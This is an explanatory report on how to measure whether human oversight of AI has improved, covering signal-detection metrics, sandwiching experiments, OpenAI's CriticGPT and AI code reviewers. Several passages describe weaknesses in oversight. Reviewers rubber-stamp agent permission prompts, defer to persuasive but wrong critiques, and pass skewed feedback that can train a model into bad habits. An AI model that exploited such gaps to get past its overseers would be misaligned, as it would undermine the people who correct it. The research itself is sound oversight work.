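# How to measure whether human oversight of AI has improved

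## What oversight quality means and how it is counted

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system produces, or proposes to do, and have the power to correct or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), likewise asks for a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Harm that did not happen is hard to observe, so developers usually count the verdicts of the overseer, the person who judges the output.

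### Why people review AI output, and why they now get help

Much of this reviewing happens during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they favour. If a reviewer passes a bad answer, training rewards the model for producing more like it, so the damage goes beyond one missed error. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, that unreliable feedback can reward output that only looks good.

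Other reviewers approve the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps and may stop to ask a person before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of that coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of how well people review them. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, so people guarding their own files may do better.

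People also audit AI systems. Gaube and colleagues describe overseers who review a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then ask for retraining, and compliance officers who enforce regulations and contracts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

Reviewing AI output keeps getting harder. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI's paper on a bug-finding model called CriticGPT, said that typical people could no longer evaluate model output consistently without help. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) notes that outputs grow longer and more complex with each generation of models. AI is also sometimes more accurate than people at checking. When Jain and colleagues had people and an AI fact-checker rate the same 1,918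 AI-written sentences, the people were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. Developers therefore now give reviewers critiques (written accounts of what is wrong with an output), search results, summaries and suggested verdicts, and then have to find out whether any of these improved the reviewing.

### Verdicts, critiques and satisfaction

Oversight quality is how well the overseer's verdicts separate good output from bad for a given amount of human time. People often measure something else in its place.

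The quality of a critique is different from the quality of oversight, because a reviewer can ignore an accurate critique or reject a mistaken one. The way a tool displays its findings matters as much as what it found. Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of raters different parts of the same assistant's output. They looked at 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. Unaided raters got 69.3% right, and raters who saw the assistant's search results and quoted evidence got 73.3%. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts did not do significantly better than unaided raters overall. They did much better where the assistant was right (86% against 71.3%) but worse where it was wrong. Both aided groups saw the same assistant's evidence, but the raters who also saw its conclusions relied on them.

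The other stand-in for oversight quality is how reviewers feel about the tool. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned screen for checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. The new screen listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant step. Twelve people judged answers with both the old and new screens, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants appreciated the easier navigation, and when they found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen, compared with 271 with the old one. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two correct verdicts out of 48.

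The study's averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each screen. The two extra correct verdicts with the new screen came from good answers that people had rejected with the old one. Participants' confidence in the wrong answers they let through rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Twelve people are too few to settle much, but a satisfaction survey would have shown progress even though participants missed as many errors as before.

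### The four outcomes of a review

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 AI answers, of which 50 are wrong. To score the overseer, testers need a reference answer for each AI answer, which is a verdict they treat as correct because it comes from experts, an answer key or a test. Each review then has one of four outcomes.

| | The answer is wrong | The answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer flags it | Catch: 40 | False alarm: 95 |
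| The overseer passes it | Miss: 10 | Correct pass: 855 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the overseer flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Other fields call it recall, hit rate or sensitivity. The remaining 20% are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the overseer flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision looks at the same flags from the other side and asks how many of them were deserved: 40 of 135, or about 30%. F1 combines precision and catch rate in a type of average that stays low if either one is low. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, 895 of 1,000. (Terms vary. Some papers treat approval as the "positive" verdict and so call a miss a false positive.)

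A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because an overseer who flags every answer catches every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, gives the example of a 99% catch rate with a 58% false-alarm rate. Among the 1,000 answers above, such an overseer would find nearly all 50 errors but also reject about 550 good answers. *Beyond Accuracy* adds a stricter count, the "right-reason hit", which credits a rejection only if the overseer names the actual fault, so that a generally suspicious overseer doesn't get credit for lucky rejections.

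Accuracy has a worse flaw when errors are rare. An overseer who approved all 1,000 answers without reading them would score 95%, while the one who found 40 errors would score only 89.5%.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats all of human oversight as signal detection. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well someone can tell bad outputs from good ones (sensitivity in a narrower sense) and how readily they flag an output (their criterion).

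### The same reviewer with more errors to find

If this overseer reviews a second batch of 1,000 answers, 500 of them wrong, at the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, the overseer catches 400 errors, misses 100 and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 correct answers.

| Measure | How to calculate it | 50 wrong | 500 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | catches ÷ wrong answers | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ correct answers | 10% | 10% |
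| Precision | catches ÷ all flags | 30% | 89% |
| F1 | 2 × catches ÷ (2 × catches + false alarms + misses) | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | right verdicts ÷ all verdicts | 89.5% | 85% |

Precision has tripled and F1 has nearly doubled, and the reviewer is no better at the job. Accuracy has even gone down. What changed is the prevalence, the share of reviewed items that contain an error. If *h* is the catch rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the prevalence, then

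precision = *hp* ÷ (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When errors are rare, false alarms far outnumber caught errors, because even a small false-alarm rate applies to many correct answers. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) notes that, in general, prevalence affects precision but not the catch rate or the false-alarm rate. This follows from the formulas, but people may well change how they search when there is little to find, and then all three measures change.

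A team that tests its reviewers on a set full of planted errors (errors that testers insert on purpose) will see high precision, then see it fall sharply on ordinary work, where errors are rarer. A team that launches an AI assistant for reviewers in the same month as a weaker model might credit the assistant for a rise in precision that happened because the weaker model makes more errors.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, shows that the choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. It compares two judges on 1,000 items, of which 83 contain a violation. Judge A catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B scores higher on both F1 and accuracy. A scores higher on balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of violation-free items passed, by 0.81 to 0.75. The paper recommends balanced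 accuracy because it does not depend on prevalence. In the table above, balanced accuracy would be 85% in both columns.

Their argument fits their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave. A judge's errors shrink the measured gap between two models. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the judge's catch rate and its false-alarm rate, so higher balanced accuracy means less shrinkage. The overseer above flags 13.5% of the first batch and 45% of the second, a gap of 31.5 points, while the true gap is 45 points.

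A is not necessarily the better judge for someone guarding against harm. A catches 16 more bad items but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra catch. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, while balanced accuracy treats one miss as being as bad as about 11 false alarms because the test has 83 bad items and 917 good ones. That ratio comes from the mix of items in the test, not from a judgment about how much harm a violation does.

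### Win rates

A win rate is the share of comparisons that one critic wins when raters see two critiques of the same output side by side and say which they prefer. It does not use the four outcomes. It is cheap to collect and needs no reference answer. Collot and colleagues note that head-to-head comparison also produces balanced labels, so plain accuracy is a reasonable score for a judge if someone knows which option is really better.

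A win rate usually records only how often evaluators preferred one critic's critiques to another's. Because it is relative, a critic that finds one bug in ten may win every time against a critic that finds none, and someone who saw only the 100% win rate would not know that nine bugs remain. Evaluators can also prefer a critique that doesn't change anyone's verdict on the output.

### What the help costs in time

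Humans are able to judge most AI outputs. A competent person with a free week could check almost any single piece of code that an agent writes, but agents write too much code for reviewers to spend that long on each piece. A change that improves the review of each item but takes more reviewer time can therefore make oversight worse overall.

If the overseer in the example needs two minutes per answer, the first batch takes about 33 hours and yields 40 catches. An AI critic then raises the catch rate from 80% to 88%, but reading and checking its critiques doubles the time per answer. In the same 33 hours, the overseer now checks only 500 answers, which contain about 25 errors, and catches 22 of them. The catch rate has risen, but the number of errors caught has fallen by almost half. The result could be very different if the critic also selected which 500 answers to check. Conversely, a tool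 that slightly lowers the catch rate but halves the reading time can leave fewer errors uncaught.

Published studies seldom allow this calculation. Jain and colleagues do report speeds of 25.2 ratings per hour for unaided raters in their first round and 14.8 for raters with AI evidence in a later one, but the later group rated only sentences that the AI found difficult, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown the assistant caused. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a method called READY, which fixes a reliability target and measures how much human review a system needs to reach it. Two systems only 0.3 points apart in unaided accuracy needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same 76% target, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

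Hours are not interchangeable either. If Anthropic's testers are any guide, the fiftieth approval of the day gets much less attention than the first.

### Comparing people with help, people without it, the model and experts

Showing that oversight has improved requires something to compare it with. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) set out a design that many later studies resemble. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task in question. Because this is hard to study before such systems exist, Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used a proposal from the researcher Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which the model knows more than non-experts but does worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers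 from the model without expert help, and experts are involved only at the end, to mark the answers.

Bowman and colleagues tried this on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, often specialised ones. The questions in QuALITY are about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, not enough to read the story. Participants answered 100 questions with the model, chatting with it as they liked, and then another 100 without it.

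| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants unaided | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Comparing the assisted score with the unaided score shows that the help made a difference. Comparing it with the model's own score shows that the people contributed something, which matters because participants who merely copied the model on QuALITY would also have raised their scores by more than ten points. Comparing it with the expert score shows how far the assisted participants still fell short. They closed a little over half of the gap between their unaided score and the experts' on MMLU, and somewhat more on QuALITY.

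The experiment was small, and the paper acknowledges its limitations. No experts took part, so the last row comes from earlier publications, and its QuALITY figure is for people without a time limit. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers of a superhuman system would not. The time limit on QuALITY kept the time participants spent roughly equal with and without help. MMLU had no time limit, and participants exchanged almost eleven turns with the model per question, so part of the MMLU gain may reflect more effort. The scores measure how often participants picked the correct answer, not how often they caught the model in a mistake.

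### Unequal errors, unequal raters and persuasive critiques

Even a study with the proper comparisons, a known prevalence and a record of the time can produce misleading numbers.

The four-outcome table counts every miss equally. Missing a clumsy variable name lowers a code reviewer's catch rate as much as missing a security hole, and a new tool can raise that rate by finding more clumsy names. Fixing this requires severity weights, which make serious errors count for more, and somebody has to choose them.

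Overseers differ as much as errors do. Bowman and colleagues had five participants per test and excluded one from each, because the design requires people who know less than the model. The participant excluded from MMLU scored 84% unaided, while the other four averaged 57%. On QuALITY, the excluded participant scored 89% and the others averaged 49%. Including the excluded MMLU participant would have raised the group's average by more than five points, which is as large as many of the gains that developers report for AI assistance. The same people can also improve over time. Between the first and last rounds of Jain and colleagues' study, unaided accuracy in the rater pool rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By the last round, the evidence display no longer helped, and raters did worse when shown the assistant's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence than with no help. Had the researchers compared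 assisted raters in the last round with unaided raters in the first, they could have credited the assistant with improvement that came from practice.

Critiques that persuade without being right are the hardest to measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, describes the risk that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims because the model made them sound confident and plausible. With the model's help, participants' average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, but on questions where their combined vote reached the scale's maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Average accuracy can completely hide this overreliance, because an assistant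 that is usually right raises accuracy even as people stop checking it. Shi and colleagues found that raters with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

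## CriticGPT: win rates, planted bugs and false claims

In June 2024 OpenAI published its work on CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of code produced by ChatGPT. The company hoped it would help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for RLHF catch more bugs. The model, now outdated, belonged to the GPT-4 family and commented on short pieces of Python without running them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that research of this kind was not suitable for deployment.

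*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the paper on CriticGPT, scored critics by win rate, how many planted bugs they caught and how often they made false claims. Developers still report these measures for critics. In a lesser-known experiment in the paper's appendix, OpenAI tested whether a critic made people's verdicts more accurate and found no significant effect.

### How OpenAI tested the critic

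The contractors came from the pool that trained ChatGPT and had a median of five years' self-reported experience with Python. Each took one of ChatGPT's answers and edited the code to plant a subtle bug. In one example, the original function creates *n* separate empty lists, and the altered version creates *n* references to a single list, so a change made through one reference appears in all of them. The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review.

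To stop people from planting obvious bugs, OpenAI asked them to run an AI critic on the altered code and check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both its researchers and the critics to find.

Contractors then looked at four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on these questions:

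- Does it point out the planted bug?
- Does it miss any clear and severe problem? (The paper calls a critique that misses none "comprehensive".)
- Does it contain at least one nitpick, a small and unhelpful complaint?
- Does it contain at least one fake problem?
- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall, compared with the other three?

In the evaluation no contractor rated their own critique, because people had tended to overrate their own work during data collection.

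OpenAI also used a second set of code with naturally occurring bugs. These were ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had scored low and found a clear fault in. For both sets, raters saw a description of the known bug.

Every item in both sets therefore contained a bug, so the column for correct answers in the previous section's four-outcome table would be empty. The paper can show how often a critic invents extra faults in faulty code, but not how often a critic, or a person using one, would reject correct code.

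The raters also came from the same pool of people that the critic beat at finding bugs, so their ratings may be wrong. A rater who doesn't know a library well may mark a true claim about it as fake, and one who overlooked the same bug as the critic may call the critique comprehensive. Only the question about the known bug avoids this problem, because raters are given the answer.

### What a 63% win rate means

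On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to one written by an unaided contractor 62.8% of the time, with a tie counting as half a win. The paper also converts win rates into Elo points, the rating system used in chess. If critic A has rating *R*ₐ and critic B has rating *R*ᵦ, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

A win rate of P corresponds to an Elo gap of 400 × log₁₀(P ÷ (1 − P)). For a win rate of 62.8%, this is 400 × log₁₀(0.628 ÷ 0.372), or about 91 points. Elo is convenient for placing several critics on one scale because the gaps add up. But it contains no more information than the wins, so a win by 7 to 6 counts as much as a win by 7 to 1.

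The paper reports 69% confidence intervals, which extend about one standard error on either side of the estimate. Most readers expect 95% intervals, which are nearly twice as wide, so the table includes a rough conversion to 95% intervals.

| Comparison on natural bugs | Win rate | 69% interval (printed) | 95% interval (approximate) | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against unaided contractors | 62.8% | 60.5 to 65.1 | 58 to 67 | 91 |
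| Contractors with CriticGPT against unaided contractors | 60.4% | 58.0 to 62.8 | 56 to 65 | 73 |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6 to 65.8 | 57 to 69 | 90 |

All three wider intervals lie entirely above 50%, so the preferences are unlikely to be due to chance. The strength of the preferences is less certain, since CriticGPT's lead over contractors could be between about 60 and 125 Elo points. OpenAI computed the intervals by resampling its data. If it resampled comparisons rather than raters, the intervals also leave out some of the variance between raters. Researchers in medical imaging have worked on this problem for decades.

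In the table, CriticGPT led contractors by 91 Elo points on natural bugs and led ordinary ChatGPT by 90. If Elo gaps add up here, raters liked ChatGPT's critiques of natural bugs about as much as the contractors' own. On planted bugs, raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, a gap of at least 240 points. Switching from natural to planted bugs thus widened the lead over people by about 150 points, while CriticGPT's special training gave it a lead of about 90 points over ChatGPT on natural bugs. Readers can therefore conclude very little from a win rate unless they know the test set.

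OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), used the middle row as its headline result, saying that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". In the experiment, another contractor preferred the assisted critique in about 60% of comparisons. That may well be a sign of better reviewing, but nobody in this comparison had to decide whether the code was right.

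Critiques from contractors working with CriticGPT also had no higher a win rate than those from CriticGPT alone, even though the paper's figures on false claims suggest that the contractors added something.

### Longer critiques find more bugs and make more false claims

Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique and could run the code. OpenAI's researchers thought this was mainly because unaided contractors wrote fewer comments, then because they had gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, and then because some bugs were very hard to find. The researchers also say that some people could surely beat the models. They compared the models with the reviewers OpenAI was paying, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to give those reviewers a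 tool, but it is weak evidence of how the models compare with experts.

The models also nitpicked and hallucinated problems much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT, but the researchers still described its rate as quite high.

These results are connected, because a critique that flags twenty lines is more likely than one that flags two to include the faulty line, and also more likely to include a false claim. OpenAI found throughout the project that critics that hallucinated more bugs also caught more real ones. A developer can therefore raise a critic's catch rate by making it write more.

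OpenAI built a search procedure to control this. The critic has to quote a piece of the code and comment on it, and the procedure forces it to start another quotation where it might otherwise have stopped. At each round the critic writes four possible continuations of each draft, and the procedure keeps the best two. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques. A reward model, trained to predict contractors' overall ratings, scores each one, and the procedure picks the critique with the highest value of

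reward score + (length bonus × number of quoted passages).

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. OpenAI tried four settings, which produced critiques with an average of two, three, four and five quoted passages. Settings that produced more comprehensive critiques also produced more nitpicks and hallucinations.

A single point on the precision-recall curve is hard to interpret without the rest of the curve. CriticGPT without the search made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but on natural bugs it could also be less comprehensive. Whether it looked like an improvement might therefore have depended on whether someone measured only precision or only recall. Two critics are easier to compare when their critiques have the same rate of false claims or the same length.

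OpenAI did not know which point on the curve was best for training. Finding out would have meant collecting feedback and training a model separately for each setting, which was too expensive.

Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT made fewer false claims than the models did at a similar level of comprehensiveness. The contractor started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in. Contractors often left CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors, but not more so than CriticGPT's alone.

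So the contractors mostly filtered the model's critiques, removing some false claims but seldom finding bugs the model had missed. This is useful, but oversight still depends on the share of bugs the model finds, and starting from a finished critique may even discourage people from looking for others. Including a group of contractors who wrote their own comments before seeing the model's would have helped test for that effect. The paper also doesn't report assisted contractors' time separately, so we can't tell whether they caught more bugs per hour.

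### Why a known bug made raters agree

OpenAI used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely contractors agreed when they rated the same critique. The statistic is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Agreement was clearly highest on whether the critique mentioned the known bug, and lower on whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or hallucinated a problem.

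They also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. They disagreed most on poorly rated ChatGPT code that came with no description of a known bug, and agreed considerably more on code with planted bugs.

A known bug makes the rater's job much easier because much of the work is then comparing two short descriptions. Otherwise, the rater has to understand the code, find its faults, check every claim in the critique and decide how much each fault and claim matters. OpenAI found that known bugs helped in training too. Critics trained only on ratings of unaltered code did far worse in automated evaluations by GPT-4, and the researchers suspected that disagreement among raters had led to a poorer reward model for these critics.

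Higher agreement among raters does not necessarily mean higher accuracy. A description of one bug draws every rater's attention to that bug, so they may all prefer the critique that mentions it and overlook another fault. Planting a bug provides a reliable way to check whether a critique caught that bug, but this only partly supports the raters' overall preference.

### The answers rated "flawless"

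OpenAI also tested CriticGPT on ordinary training data, most of it not code. CriticGPT critiqued answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where the critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor reported that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

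The 24% and 6% have different denominators, so they don't show a fourfold improvement in catching errors. The 24% is a share of the answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% is a share of "flawless" answers in general. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers. A second contractor without critiques would downgrade about 60 of them. Contractors with critiques would also downgrade 60 if CriticGPT flagged 250 of the 1,000, but 120 if it flagged 500. The paper doesn't report the share that CriticGPT flagged.

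Even in the first of these cases, CriticGPT would have been useful, because contractors would have needed to re-read only a quarter of the answers to downgrade the same number. But it would have helped by narrowing down which answers to review, which doesn't necessarily make anyone a better reviewer.

The critiques may also have persuaded some contractors to downgrade answers for flaws that didn't exist. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. OpenAI could have measured the effect of selection by giving the same flagged answers to another group of contractors without the critiques. If that group had also downgraded 24%, the whole benefit would have come from selection. Experts would still have needed to check a sample of the downgrades, since the second rating could be the wrong one.

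### When people had to pick the correct program

The appendix experiment comes closest to measuring oversight quality as this report defines it. OpenAI took hard programming-competition problems, which come with test suites that show whether a program works. For each problem, it collected one ChatGPT solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which was correct, without running the code. Some had a critique of each solution, and the others had none.

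Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Contractors did well on the easier problems and much worse on the hardest ones, so a critic had plenty of room to help. They were slightly more accurate with critiques, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers called the results "broadly negative".

Their explanation was that ChatGPT rarely solved problems this hard, so they had to generate many attempts to get one correct program, whereas the critic got a single attempt at each critique and couldn't find the bugs that remained in the failing programs. It was also an early critic, without the search procedure. The finished CriticGPT, or one with more computing power per critique, might have done better.

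Still, this result deserves more weight than its place in an appendix suggests, because it comes from the only experiment in the paper that compares people's verdicts with a reference answer, both with and without a critic. The other results show that raters liked the critics' critiques, that these mentioned more of the known bugs, and that contractors who read them changed some ratings. Those findings make better verdicts plausible, but OpenAI couldn't detect an improvement when it measured the verdicts directly.

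The contractors' task also differs from the main experiments. If a critic complains about both programs, the contractor has to work out which complaint is true and serious. A critic can be good at mentioning bugs in faulty code and still be of little help with this.

OpenAI's researchers proposed an even stricter test. Since the feedback is meant to train a model, they wrote that an ideal evaluation would train one model on feedback from assisted contractors and another on feedback from unassisted ones, then compare the code the two models write. Because of the cost, they didn't run this test and instead assumed that catching more bugs leads to better feedback and so to a better model.

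They also said this could fail because a critic may remove some human biases and introduce new ones. For example, unaided contractors might miss 30% of bugs more or less at random, which weakens the training signal. Assisted contractors might miss only 15% but nearly always miss the same type, such as files that a program opens and never closes. The model in training would then get almost no penalty for leaving files open and could learn to do it, so the training signal can point in the wrong direction even though the contractors catch more bugs.

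### Do planted bugs stand for natural ones?

OpenAI's planted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones, and contractors found them harder to spot, as one would expect since the people planting them were trying to get them past a critic. OpenAI also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled with this, which suggests that planting left no obvious traces.

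The set of natural bugs is also biased, because it contains only bugs that a contractor had already noticed. Neither set contains the bugs that everyone missed, which are the ones better oversight most needs to catch, so results on natural bugs probably make catching bugs look easier than it is.

Training on planted bugs caused a subtler problem. Most of CriticGPT's training data contained them, and relative to ChatGPT, the version without the search procedure did better on planted bugs than on natural ones. OpenAI attributed this to the critic having learned to leave out many types of error that contractors seldom planted. A team that tracks only the catch rate on planted bugs would see this critic improve while it stopped mentioning some of the errors that occur in ordinary work. The team could notice this by also testing on natural bugs, as OpenAI did.

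Later studies suggest a different conclusion about how hard planted bugs are to catch compared with real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI models as reviewers of hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing chips. For 42 designs, it had one version with a real bug, which an AI model had made when writing the code, and one with a planted bug, made by automatically changing a single operation. Together, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Both conditions also included the same correct designs, which the models wrongly rejected at almost the same rate in each (22% and 21%).

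Planted bugs were harder to catch than natural ones in OpenAI's study and easier in Mahmud's, probably because of how they were planted. OpenAI paid people to make bugs subtle and had them check the bugs against a critic, while an automatic change, such as a flipped comparison, often leaves one visibly odd symbol in otherwise sensible code. No general rule converts a catch rate on planted bugs into one on natural bugs.

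Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) report a far larger gap in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. Their best model had an F1 of 0.847 on 100 planted bugs and 0.066 on 50 real pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Most of that gap may come from differences other than planting. The planted samples had a median length of 5 lines, compared with 117 for the real ones. The answer key for the real ones came automatically from the lines developers had changed to fix the bug, and a fix often includes reformatting and other edits to code that was never wrong. On a separate set of 50 real pull requests, for which people had chosen the comments a good reviewer should make, the same model had an F1 of 0.364. This isn't a clean comparison because the pull requests were different, but it suggests that the 0.066 partly reflects a poor answer key.

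Mahmud also found errors in his answer key. He inspected designs that had failed their tests and found that six labelled as buggy worked correctly and had failed because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the reviewers' apparent misses in the original set of 120 pairs. When real misses are rare, a few wrong reference answers can account for most of the measured miss rate.

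Some evidence supports planting bugs. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), experts tried to judge whether a bug had occurred naturally or an AI model had injected it, and the study found no evidence that they could reliably tell. But a test also needs a realistic mix of bugs, and a set of believable ones can still contain too many of one type and none of another.

### Naming the fault, and leaving correct work alone

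Later datasets have filled some of the gaps in OpenAI's design. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions to hard problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Some solutions are correct, and experts have marked or described the errors in the others. The flaws in one medical dataset are natural mistakes by a model, but experts wrote the flawed science solutions, and a model produced flawed mathematics solutions on request. The researchers say that the errors may differ from those of a model that is trying to deceive its overseer.

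FindTheFlaws separately measures whether a reviewer can tell correct solutions from flawed ones and whether the reviewer can then identify the error. On that medical dataset, the best model had an F1 of 0.94 on the first task and named the right error in 80% of the flawed solutions. A single clinician had an F1 of 0.55 and named the right error in 34%. F1 and the percentage of errors named are on different scales, so the difference between them has no meaning by itself. On a science dataset, GPT-4o was about as good as two other models at recognising flawed solutions, but worse at saying what was wrong with them.

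For the hardest task, researchers selected arguments that reached the right conclusion about whether a program was correct but gave the wrong reasons. The best model found the fault in 40% of them. Human experts matched the answer key only 26% of the time, but this may reflect the limits of the key as much as the experts' ability, because skilled programmers can describe the same fault in different ways. Another AI model decided whether two descriptions matched, which adds some error.

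A human overseer who accepts this kind of argument will record the correct verdict, so their accuracy will not fall. But they will also have accepted a false claim, and a similar claim may support the wrong verdict next time.

Mahmud measured the same thing in code. Two AI models checked the reasons given for every correct detection of a buggy design, and a third settled disagreements. A person reviewed every explanation marked as false. Overall, 94% of the detections named the real defect. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy designs but explained only 41% correctly, so its catch rate included many faults it had not found.

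His benchmark also includes a correct version of every design, which CriticGPT's test sets lacked. The 12 models reviewing the designs missed a bug 59 times in total and rejected a correct design 325 times. Eleven of them missed no more than 3.5% of bugs but rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs. Nearly all of them would have looked excellent on a test with only buggy designs. GPT-4.1, for example, missed 1.8% of the bugs but rejected more than half of the correct designs.

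Mahmud's reviewers were AI models working alone. An experiment with engineers is needed to find out whether they would also reject the correct designs after reading the models' complaints.

### Measuring a code reviewer that people use

By late 2025, an AI reviewer was checking every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day outside the company. Unlike CriticGPT, it could search the whole codebase and run code. Trębacz and colleagues describe how OpenAI built and evaluated it.

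They chose precision over recall, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. In their formula, a comment is worth making when this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If a correct comment saves *S*, checking it takes *V* and a false alarm does further damage *F*, the reviewer should comment when the chance of being right is above a threshold of (*V* + *F*) ÷ (*S* + *F*). Suppose checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does further damage equal to 20 minutes, in lost time and trust. For a bug that would take an hour to fix later, the threshold is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. For one that would take ten hours, it is 30 ÷ 620, or about 5%. If the flaw would take less than 10 minutes to fix later, even a comment that is certain to be right wastes time. The best precision therefore depends on the possible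 bug's severity, so a single target for all comments makes little sense without severity weights.

A reviewer that has become more precise may be better for engineers but worse as a training signal. Trębacz and colleagues write that automated checks during training can be over-sensitive, since the priority there is to catch as many mistakes as possible. For engineers reading comments on their own work, avoiding false alarms matters more.

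OpenAI measured precision by having people rate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects and counting how many were incorrect or unimportant. Trębacz said in a talk with the same title as the post, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge comments on code that wasn't theirs. Several times, she had thought a comment on her own old code was wrong, and found only after an hour of digging that the model was right. If this is common, quick ratings make a reviewer look less precise than it is, especially when it finds subtle bugs.

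To measure recall, Trębacz and colleagues took issues in OpenAI's codebase that an earlier reviewer model had raised and people had confirmed, and counted how many the new reviewer found again. This works well for checking that a cheaper or faster version has not lost much. It can't measure the share of all bugs that the reviewer finds, since bugs that the earlier model missed are not on the list. The new reviewer may miss the same kinds of bugs as the earlier one and still have high recall on this test. Bugs that only the new reviewer finds don't count towards its recall either, as the researchers acknowledge. The reviewer recovered more of the known issues in human-written code than in code written by OpenAI's coding model, Codex.

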